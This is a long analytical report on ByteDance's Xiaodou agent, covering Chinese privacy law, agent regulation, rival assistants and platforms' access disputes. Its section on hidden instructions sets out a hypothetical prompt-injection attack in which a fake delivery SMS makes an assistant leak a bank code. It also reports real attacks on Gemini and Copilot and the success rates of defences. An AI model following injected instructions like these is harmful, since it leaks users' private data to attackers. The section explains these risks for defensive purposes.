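China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company to tell people who is handling their data, why, how long it will be kept and how they can exercise their rights. The company may normally keep data only for the shortest time the purpose requires. That might be a day or two for a parcel notice, while a record of a nut allergy could be kept for as long as the person uses the assistant. Xiaodou users would therefore learn very little about how long their data is kept from a policy that said only "as long as necessary".

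The law also gives people the right to withdraw consent easily, after which the company must normally delete their data. This is harder to apply to an assistant that draws conclusions from the data. Suppose a user connects Apple Health for a month, Xiaodou notes that they sleep badly before deadlines, and the user then disconnects Apple Health. The duty to delete should cover the note as well as the sleep records, because the note is also information about the user's health. The user could look for the note on the "About you" page, but its absence there wouldn't prove that ByteDance had deleted it from its servers.

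### Health data, other people's messages and an employer's files

Health data is "sensitive personal information" under the law, as are financial accounts, records of a person's movements and all data about children under 14. A company may handle such data only for a specific purpose and only when it has a real need to. When it relies on consent, it must ask for it separately, so one tick for the whole user agreement isn't enough.

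科技狐's reviewer connected Apple Health to Xiaodou and soon received unrequested advice about sleep. That is a fair use of the data if the consent screen mentioned such advice. Using the same records to advertise mattresses on Douyin would need new consent because the purpose is different. Apple's store rules also forbid apps from using health data for advertising.

Text messages and contacts are more difficult because much of the information belongs to other people. A friend who texts the user "I'm just out of hospital" hasn't chosen to tell ByteDance. The law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family matters, but not companies that provide them with a service. ByteDance also can't easily argue that it needs the message to fulfil a contract, since it has none with the friend. It could avoid much of the problem by having the phone pick out delivery notices and send only those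 to its servers. It's unclear from the launch reports whether Xiaodou works this way.

The user of a company Feishu account may not have the right to grant access to its data. An employee can agree to share their own calendar, but a shared folder may hold customers' phone numbers, colleagues' salaries and unpublished plans. The employer is usually responsible for the personal data, and letting an outside service read the plans could weaken a later claim that they were trade secrets.

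According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies whose agents share data with outside model providers need data processing agreements, controls over those providers and an assessment of the effects on personal information. An employee who taps "connect" hasn't put any of these in place. ByteDance also makes Feishu, but a company that lets ByteDance store its documents hasn't necessarily agreed to let a consumer app search them. The Phoenix test doesn't mention whether the reviewer's employer had to approve the connection.

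### Rules written for agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first to treat agents systematically as a separate subject of regulation. Xiaodou closely fits their definition of an agent, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

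The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main security risks. According to the translation published by Sinocism, the guidelines call for tools that detect and block abnormal agent behaviour and help with recovery. The guidelines are policy guidance, so a user with a complaint would still rely mainly on the data protection law.

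Several narrower documents surround them:

- **October 2025:** The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025) set security requirements for agents' actions. Standards of this type are voluntary.
- **June 2026:** China's market regulator approved national standards for connecting agents to one another, partly to prevent impersonation and data leaks, as 21世纪经济报道's *工信部：推进AI隐私保护等标准研制* (2026) reported.
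- **July 2026:** Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies signed a voluntary pact on agents and personal information, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). It is unclear whether ByteDance was one of them.
- **By September 2026:** Banks and technology companies, including ByteDance's cloud business, had written a standard against agents reading or operating financial apps without the institution's permission, as described in 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), an opinion column.

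Draft Chinese rules on human-like AI, described in Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, would have required providers to get separate consent before training models on people's interactions with their services. The draft dealt largely with companionship and emotional dependence, so it may not apply to an assistant that does tasks such as ordering cat food.

Draft rules for companies that handle very large amounts of personal data could change more for Xiaodou's users. The Cyberspace Administration published them in August 2026 and took comments until 7 September. The text in 央视网's *国家网信办就《大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026) sets several conditions for which companies are covered, including having data on more than 10 million people. An expert quoted by 吴 (2026), in *个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善*, counts Douyin among the platforms covered, and Doubao has more than 400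 million users.

Under the draft, a covered company would have to list, for each function, what data it collects, which phone permissions it uses and how often. The frequency would be especially useful to know for Xiaodou, since the Phoenix reviewer learned only by asking that it checked Feishu in the background. Users could also switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a company had attached to them. If the company had a valid reason not to delete something, it would have to reply within 15 working days. It would also have to store data collected in China inside the country.

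### Instructions hidden in outside text

An AI model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into the user's account. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described this method in 2023 and called it indirect prompt injection.

None of the early reviewers tested Xiaodou for this weakness, and no published evidence shows that it has been exploited there. For any assistant with similar access, an attack could go like this:

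1. The attacker sends a text message that looks like a delivery notice, with an added sentence telling AI assistants to find the latest bank code and post it in a certain document.
2. The assistant reads the message while looking for parcels.
3. It treats the added sentence as part of its job and searches the other messages.
4. It copies the code into a document that the attacker can open.

An assistant that can both read private data and send messages is dangerous because it can leak what it reads. Either permission alone is fairly harmless, since the assistant would have little to leak or no obvious way to leak it. Permission to make purchases adds a way to lose money. Text messages are particularly sensitive because they often contain security codes for other accounts, and because anyone with the user's phone number can write to the assistant through them.

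Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on widely used assistants. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair put instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When a user asked Google's Gemini about upcoming appointments, the instructions could make it delete events or operate home devices. The same year, the company Aim Security showed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. Google and Microsoft fixed the reported problems.

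In both cases the user first had to ask the assistant something. Proactive service removes that step. An assistant that checks messages by itself can read the attacker's text while the user is asleep.

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and colleagues, measured the risk with 97 everyday tasks in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat. Attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in just under 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect hidden instructions cut this to 8%. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. Three months later, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different test.

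Current models may do better still, but even a low success rate matters when attempts are easy to repeat. If each message has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends one person 100 different messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends one message to each of a million users would succeed about 10,000 times.

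Caixin Global's *China's AI boom raises the stakes for personal data protection* (2026) cites a warning from CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, that Chinese AI models commonly have weaknesses that leak information. Carefully written inputs can make these models reveal personal data and login details.

Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions, or adding a detector, helps most against attacks that resemble known ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. It is safer to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", from the same year, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the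 outside world. An assistant with Xiaodou's connectors can have all three, so by this rule a person should approve its riskier actions.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried a stricter design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another reads the outside text but can't change the plan. Fixed rules then control where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in *AgentDojo* with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a small drop for tasks the user specifies in advance, but the design would be harder to use for proactive service, where the assistant has to read the messages before it knows what the task is.

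Some of Xiaodou's known limits would help against attacks. In ByteDance's video, it asks before ordering, and users can't enter a phone number for it to call. Confirmation wouldn't stop every attack, though. A seller could hide text in a product description that makes an assistant recommend that product, and the user would then approve an order for a bad choice. Until outsiders have tested Xiaodou, the simplest precaution is to leave text messages and company files disconnected unless a task needs them.

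### Whether the exchange is fair

科技狐's reviewer acknowledged that some people would see using Xiaodou as selling their private data. The reviewer thought the exchange could be acceptable if people know what they are giving, keep control of it and get a more efficient service that suits them better. This is reasonable, since an assistant that knows nothing about a person can't do much for them.

But people can't easily foresee what Xiaodou will conclude from their Douyin history, even if a permission screen discloses that it will read it. The same reviewer had only logged in and granted access, and was amazed by the truck-game suggestions. The argument also covers only the person who accepts the exchange, not the friend who mentioned the hospital and gets no reminders in return.

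Users have less control as the assistant's memory grows, because a new assistant would lack what the old one has learned. In an essay on personal agents, Ifanr compares a new assistant to a colleague on their first day, who doesn't know which relative is lactose intolerant or that the user has failed at three diets in six months. Investors see this effect as an advantage. According to an analysts' note cited by 中财网, deeper memory makes it harder for users to switch and makes them more willing to pay.

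Suppose a rival assistant would save a user ten minutes a week more than Xiaodou, but the user would have to spend five hours teaching it what Xiaodou had already learned. The user would need 30 weeks to recover that time. If the user could transfer most of the memory and spend one hour correcting it, they would need only six weeks. The difference gives ByteDance room to raise prices or fall behind its rivals without losing that user.

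The lock-in is limited because a rival could learn a good deal from the same calendar and files, and users would benefit from losing some outdated memories. A rival would have more trouble replacing what people tell Xiaodou directly and what it infers from their Douyin history.

### A memory that belongs to the user

Google has made moving to Gemini easier. According to Ifanr's essay, users can paste in a summary of themselves written by their old assistant, or upload past conversations. Ifanr considers this only a partial solution, because a chat history doesn't show which habits still hold and which were temporary.

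Since January 2025, Chinese regulations have let people ask for their personal information to be transferred if this is technically feasible and doesn't harm others. The August draft would give large companies 30 working days to provide it in a common or machine-readable format. The right covers only information that people agreed to provide or that a company collected under a contract. A company might argue that this includes a user's statement "I don't eat nuts" but excludes its own conclusion that the user prefers quiet restaurants.

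The Stanford workshop report discussed in the essay goes further and describes a possible portable layer of memory that belongs to the user. An assistant booking dinner could read the list of foods to avoid but not the medical report behind it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, has promoted a similar idea for almost ten years through a project called Solid. Each person keeps their data in a "pod", a personal online store, and gives apps permission to read parts of it. Xiaodou, Muse and Gemini could all use the same memory in such a store, and a user could switch assistants by changing which one has permission to read it.

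The main obstacle is that companies that have spent months learning about a user have little commercial reason to store that knowledge where a competitor can read it. The essay describes even the Stanford report as quite pessimistic. Berners-Lee's long campaign hasn't persuaded the large internet companies to give up control of users' data.

Assistants would need a common way to record that a preference is old, uncertain or only a guess. A pod can block future requests, but it can't erase what an assistant has already read, so deletion would still depend on each company. A store holding someone's health, work and family details in one place would also be an attractive target, especially if a text message could trick an assistant that is allowed to read it.

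## Rival assistants and access to other companies' services

A user can allow Xiaodou to read a calendar or order cat food, but other companies decide whether to deal with an AI assistant. Xiaodou's rivals have the same problem. Amazon shut out Meta's personal agent, Muse, within two weeks of its launch.

### Muse and its ten million downloads

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It works on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and people can message it through WhatsApp, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Like Xiaodou, it remembers its user, makes unprompted suggestions and keeps working on a task after the user closes the app. *还是别太期待国产Muse了* (象先志, 2026), a Chinese column on personal agents, describes a Meta demonstration in which Muse found a school form due that day in a parent's e-mail and filled it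 in. Muse then checked the calendar, asked whether the parent wanted to volunteer as a chaperone, and sent the form once the parent approved.

Each Muse user gets a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, so Muse can visit a website and fill in its forms even if the site's owner hasn't built a connection for it. Reviewers of Xiaodou instead describe connectors and plugins, which someone has to build for each service.

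Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement, sets out several protections:

- A separate program called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed.
- Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.
- The user approves e-mails and purchases before Muse sends or makes them, and can look through a record of everything it has done.
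- Meta's advertising systems don't receive conversations or data from the user's cloud computer.

These are Meta's own descriptions. Meta also promised a later version that would encrypt the data with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta couldn't read it. This implies that Meta could read the data in the launch version.

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Meta's Muse had 10.9 million downloads in about its first 40 days, including 10.2 million in the United States (Ammon News, *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days*, 2026). Only 11 other apps, mostly games, had reached ten million US downloads that quickly since Sensor Tower began tracking apps in 2015. ChatGPT had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days (男子ハック, *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破*, 2026).

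The comparison with ChatGPT makes Muse look better than it should. ChatGPT's app came out in 2023 for iPhones only, six months after the website, so many people were already using ChatGPT without it. The app also had about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days, more than Muse had.

Advertising also helped Muse. Meta spent an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in the first part of October, up from 23% in September, though EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) notes that these shares don't show how many dollars Meta spent.

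Continued use is better evidence than downloads that people like Muse, since advertising can more easily persuade someone to install an app than to keep opening it. Sensor Tower found that 30% of US users were still using Muse after seven days and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. On 16 October, Muse had 2.5 million daily users, equal to a little under a quarter of its downloads. But two weeks is a short time to judge a product that people are supposed to rely on for years.

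### The Chinese rivals

The reviewer from Phoenix (凤凰网) names WeChat's Xiaowei, Alibaba's Qianwen Go! and Ant's Lingguang 2.0 as Xiaodou's main domestic rivals. Tencent has a second assistant, LightVela, which Phoenix described in its October summary of Caixin's reporting, and the payment app Alipay has one called Abao. *阿宝、小微和豆包* (张颖, 2026), a legal analysis of how such assistants obtain consent, covers Abao and Xiaowei in detail. Several of these assistants depend on mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat or Alipay.

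| Assistant | Status | Data and services its owner controls | How it gets permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei (小微), Tencent | Appeared in WeChat in June 2026, still in small-scale testing in October | WeChat's messages, contacts, payments and mini-program platform | The developer agrees first, then the user |
| LightVela, Tencent | Online since late September, in a trial for developers in October | The same Tencent services, and users can reach it through WeChat | No published description |
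| Qianwen Go! (千问Go！), Alibaba | Launched by late November | Taobao and Tmall shopping, fast delivery, Amap maps and rides, Fliggy travel | Alibaba can open its own services, but no published terms for others |
| Lingguang 2.0 (灵光), Ant Group | Phoenix listed it as a rival product on 25 November | Ant also runs Alipay, but it is unclear what Lingguang can use | No published description |
| Abao (阿宝), Alipay | Launched in June 2026 | Bills, orders, utility payments and about a million mini-programs | Access by default, with separate approval for sensitive actions |

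Alibaba probably has the easiest start in everyday errands, because it can tell its own shopping, map and travel businesses to work with its assistant, Qianwen, while ByteDance has to persuade outside companies to provide some of the same services. According to 象先志, less than 2% of the Qianwen product team works full-time on connecting apps. But Zheng Sishou, the head of the Qianwen app, admitted that its functions were not yet fully linked with one another, let alone with the data in the rest of Alibaba.

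Ant runs Alipay, although many people think of it as part of Alibaba. Alibaba pays Alipay to process transactions under a commercial agreement, so Alibaba's managers can't order Alipay to open its records to Qianwen.

ByteDance's most obvious gap is data from WeChat, which Tencent owns. Tencent's Xiaowei can send WeChat messages, start calls and search a user's feed of friends' posts, according to Tencent statements reported by 象先志. Xiaodou's early testers did not list WeChat among its connectors. Xiaodou may therefore have access to a record of the videos a user watched last night but not to the dinner plans they made with a friend on WeChat.

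ByteDance sells goods, restaurant vouchers and hotel rooms through Douyin, but these services partly depend on other companies. Douyin sold nearly 200 billion yuan of travel products in 2025, yet some of its hotel rooms come from the travel companies Ctrip and Tongcheng. Doubao uses Baidu Maps, the ride-hailing company Caocao for taxis, and two ticketing services for plane and train tickets.

### Amazon blocks Muse

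Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, but Meta refused, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by 20 September Amazon had blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Customers who tried to shop through Muse got an automatic message describing its access as unauthorised.

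Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit its store, that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent, and that Muse's handling of customers' login details raised security concerns. The complaint about identification is reasonable. If Amazon can't tell an agent from a person, it can't set special rules for agents or find out which agent keeps placing wrong orders.

The September reports give little of Meta's reasoning. Meta's launch announcement partly addresses the concern about login details, because Muse is supposed to use passwords without seeing them. But the user, not Amazon, approves each purchase and can inspect the record of what Muse did, so Amazon would have to trust Meta's claim that the system works.

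Liability is another concern. 象先志 points out that if an agent orders the wrong pram, the customer will probably complain to the shop. Meta has arranged some protection through Stripe's payment service Link, which offers free returns on eligible purchases. The shop may still have to take back the pram and answer the customer's questions.

Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents out, although it wasn't among its stated reasons for blocking Muse. An agent shopping for a kettle can go straight to one product, skipping the sponsored kettles a person would scroll past. Amazon earned $47 billion from advertising in the first nine months of 2025, according to Practical Ecommerce. At that rate, if agents took over 5% of shopping and advertising income fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $3 billion a year without losing any sales.

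Amazon argued in an earlier lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its user, that advertisers pay only for views by real people. It therefore had to build ways to detect and exclude automated visits, it said in the complaint, which RetailWire quoted. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to eliminate a competitor to its own AI tools, and both explanations may be true. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so it probably isn't objecting only to a flaw in Muse.

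The Perplexity case shows that the legality of an agent's access to a website can depend on where the agent runs. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. On 4 August, an appeals court lifted the ban, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

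The reasoning depended on Comet's design, which 科技日报 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令*, sets out step by step:

1. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer.
2. It sends a screenshot and the user's request to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The user's browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, so Meta would find it harder to argue that only the user is visiting Amazon. A 2016 decision also favours Amazon. In that case, which Facebook (now Meta) won, the same appeals court held that a platform could withdraw another company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

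Even a complete victory for Perplexity might not help Muse's users much, because websites could still block agents that companies are legally free to send. The August ruling removed an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to let agents in.

### Other apps and the second Doubao phone

ByteDance had similar trouble with the Doubao Phone Assistant. Within days of the first phone's release in December 2025, some owners had problems using WeChat on it, and ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of the app. For the second phone, in September 2026, it published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets app developers refuse or limit control by AI agents. TechNode reported that ByteDance promised to respect refusals.

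象先志 writes that many outside apps refused the second phone. In a journalist's test, for example, the user asked the assistant for a hot latte. It couldn't order through Taobao's fast-delivery service or JD, so it suggested Douyin. With permission, it found a branch of the coffee chain Luckin there and left the payment to the user. It also couldn't send a WeChat message during the test.

This test doesn't prove that Taobao, JD and WeChat had each formally refused, because it would have had the same result if they had not replied. 象先志 also notes that no service provider had publicly declared its position under SAEP. The column came out on 10 October, before the protocol's 30-day notice period ended, and during that period the assistant did not use an outside app unless its developer had agreed.

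象先志 quotes no explanation from any of the three, but the reasons it gives for platforms' reluctance apply to all of them. An assistant may tap the wrong button, and the customer will expect the shop to fix the mistake. An assistant that can open a chat or payment app can see private messages or spend money. If people choose products inside Doubao, the shop can't show them other products.

The last reason worries investors even when the platform owns the assistant. On Tencent's earnings call for the second quarter, the UBS analyst Kenneth Fong asked whether Xiaowei would just move existing mini-program sales into an AI system, adding computing costs and reducing advertising. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, replied that a better service would expand the WeChat ecosystem and make money in the existing ways, and that Tencent would control its costs. Tencent has to justify even its own assistant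 to investors, so it has less reason to welcome one from ByteDance.

ByteDance argues that an assistant that can work across apps saves people from switching between them. The company has covered some of the phone's AI development costs and the cost of running the models. The assistant may also bring businesses more customers, but businesses have to pay for them. Douyin raised the merchant's fee from 8% to 12% for hotel bookings that come through Doubao, which is an increase from 40 to 60 yuan on a 500-yuan room. A hotel gains only if enough of those guests would not have booked through Douyin anyway.

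### Three approaches to permission

Chinese companies have tried three ways of deciding which apps an assistant may operate. They differ mainly in what happens when a developer doesn't reply.

Alipay puts speed first. Some merchants have prepared an interface that lists the functions Abao can use and the steps that need confirmation. For other merchants, Abao reads the mini-program's screen and simulates taps. Switching to the AI version of Alipay gives it access to all mini-program services, bills and orders by default, and users have to turn off unwanted permissions one by one in the settings. Payments and medical insurance need separate approval. 张颖 warns that most people will never open those settings, so they may share their spending history without quite realising it.

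WeChat first asks developers to take part, and its guidelines published on 8 June let them choose between having WeChat identify usable functions from their existing pages and preparing the functions themselves. Meituan, JD, Ctrip and the shopping app Dewu soon joined. WeChat turns off Xiaowei's access to data from other parts of the app by default, so the user must then authorise it too.

WeChat also leaves some actions to the user. Xiaowei can suggest a product and create an order, but the user has to enter the password or approve the payment. It will write a post but won't publish it to the user's friends or send mass messages. In WeChat's example for developers, Xiaowei shows a card that opens the developer's own page, where the user chooses and pays. This is slower than leaving everything to the assistant, but the shop can still show its other products.

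Under SAEP, developers can set limits for a whole app, for particular pages or for particular purposes. They can choose among seven restrictions, from a complete ban to limits on screenshots, editing, publishing, deleting or claiming rewards. For 30 days from 14 September, the assistant could complete tasks only in the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and outside apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance planned to give it access to the remaining apps gradually, according to risk.

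| Approach | If the developer agrees | If the developer refuses | If the developer doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay's Abao | It uses the prepared interface | It stays out, but the developer has to opt out | It operates the mini-program through the screen |
| WeChat's Xiaowei | It can act once the user also agrees | It stays out | It stays out |
| SAEP on the Doubao phone | It can act within the developer's limits | It stays out | It stays out for 30 days, then gradually gains access |

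If 100 out of 1,000 developers agree, 50 refuse and 850 never reply, the assistant can use 100 services under WeChat's rule and 950 under Alipay's. Under SAEP, it starts with 100 and could eventually reach 950. The difference comes from the 850 developers who never reply, who may never have thought about the question.

It is doubtful whether SAEP can treat developers' silence as consent. Under Article 140 of China's Civil Code, silence counts as a statement of intent only if the law provides for it, the parties have agreed to it, or it matches their usual dealings. The silence of a small developer who has never dealt with ByteDance does not easily meet any of these conditions. 张颖 thinks the answer will depend on whether ByteDance publicised the protocol well enough, whether the developer can refuse without losing anything, and whether automated operation helps or harms the app.

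Search engines offer a precedent for an opt-out system. For about 30 years, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell search engines which pages not to crawl, and search engines have generally treated a missing file as permission. But a search engine usually sends visitors to the site, whereas an assistant may do the task without the user looking at the app. That makes it harder to assume that a developer who hasn't opted out agrees to the access.

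The notice period ended in mid-October, six weeks before Xiaodou's beta opened. The launch reports on Xiaodou don't mention which apps the phone assistant opened afterwards.

SAEP governs how assistants operate a phone through its screen, but Xiaodou's reported tests used connectors. The plugins that Ifanr found don't depend on SAEP either. A connector normally requires the other company to provide access, so if that company does nothing, the assistant can't use its service. This may be why Xiaodou watches prices only in Douyin's shop.

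A phone call is the only route that needs no technical cooperation, though the person who answers can still hang up. ByteDance could later let Xiaodou also operate other apps on the screen, particularly since the phone assistant's team reportedly led the work on Xiaodou. SAEP would then be directly relevant to Xiaodou's users.

### Whether people in China need a personal agent

字母榜 argued in October that agents like Muse would have little use in China. American restaurants and small businesses still do much of their work by phone and email, so an agent can take over a tedious job. In China, people already book restaurants, hotels and tickets in a few taps. An agent wouldn't make this much faster, and it would create new risks for personal data. The column still expects Chinese personal agents to take off once WeChat's agent is widely available.

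The argument is strong for a single errand. If booking a table takes 60 seconds in an app and 40 seconds through an assistant, including checking its answer, someone who books once a week saves about 17 minutes a year. Doubao can also handle many such errands without Xiaodou. By October, Doubao could direct users to a Douyin mini-program for paying water, gas and electricity bills.

The argument is much weaker for tasks that need monitoring over time. Someone waiting for concert tickets might check for an announcement once a day for 60 days. At 30 seconds a check, that takes half an hour in total, and forgetting one day could mean missing the sale. Online booking makes it quicker to buy the tickets, but the buyer still has to know when to look.

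Because so much is online, someone planning a conference trip has to update several apps separately when plans change. Good online services make it easier for an assistant to help with this, but the apps often belong to competing companies. Agents therefore often have the most trouble getting access for the tasks where people would benefit most from them.

Phones can meet part of this need without a separate agent. According to 象先志, Honor's assistant YOYO makes a calendar entry after the user buys a ticket or books a hospital appointment, and it collects parcel pickup codes. It works with information that has already reached the phone. That may be enough for someone who mainly forgets appointments and parcels.

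The available figures don't show which argument is right. Muse's popularity in the United States is consistent with both 字母榜's argument and the opposing one, since the column expects an agent to be useful there. Hotel orders through Doubao rose by more than 56% from the previous period, according to Douyin's report on the autumn holidays, but people book more hotels for holidays anyway, and some would otherwise have booked directly on Douyin.

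ByteDance could get much better evidence by giving invitation codes to a random half of the people on Xiaodou's waiting list, then comparing the two groups after three months. The important things to measure would be how often people missed a deadline or a ticket sale, how long they spent on errands, and whether those with Xiaodou still used it for more than simple questions. If 20% of people normally missed something important in three months, a trial with about 900 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%.

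The trial would also have to record which tasks failed because another company blocked Xiaodou. Otherwise, low use could mean either that people in China don't need a personal agent or that they need one with access to Taobao and WeChat.
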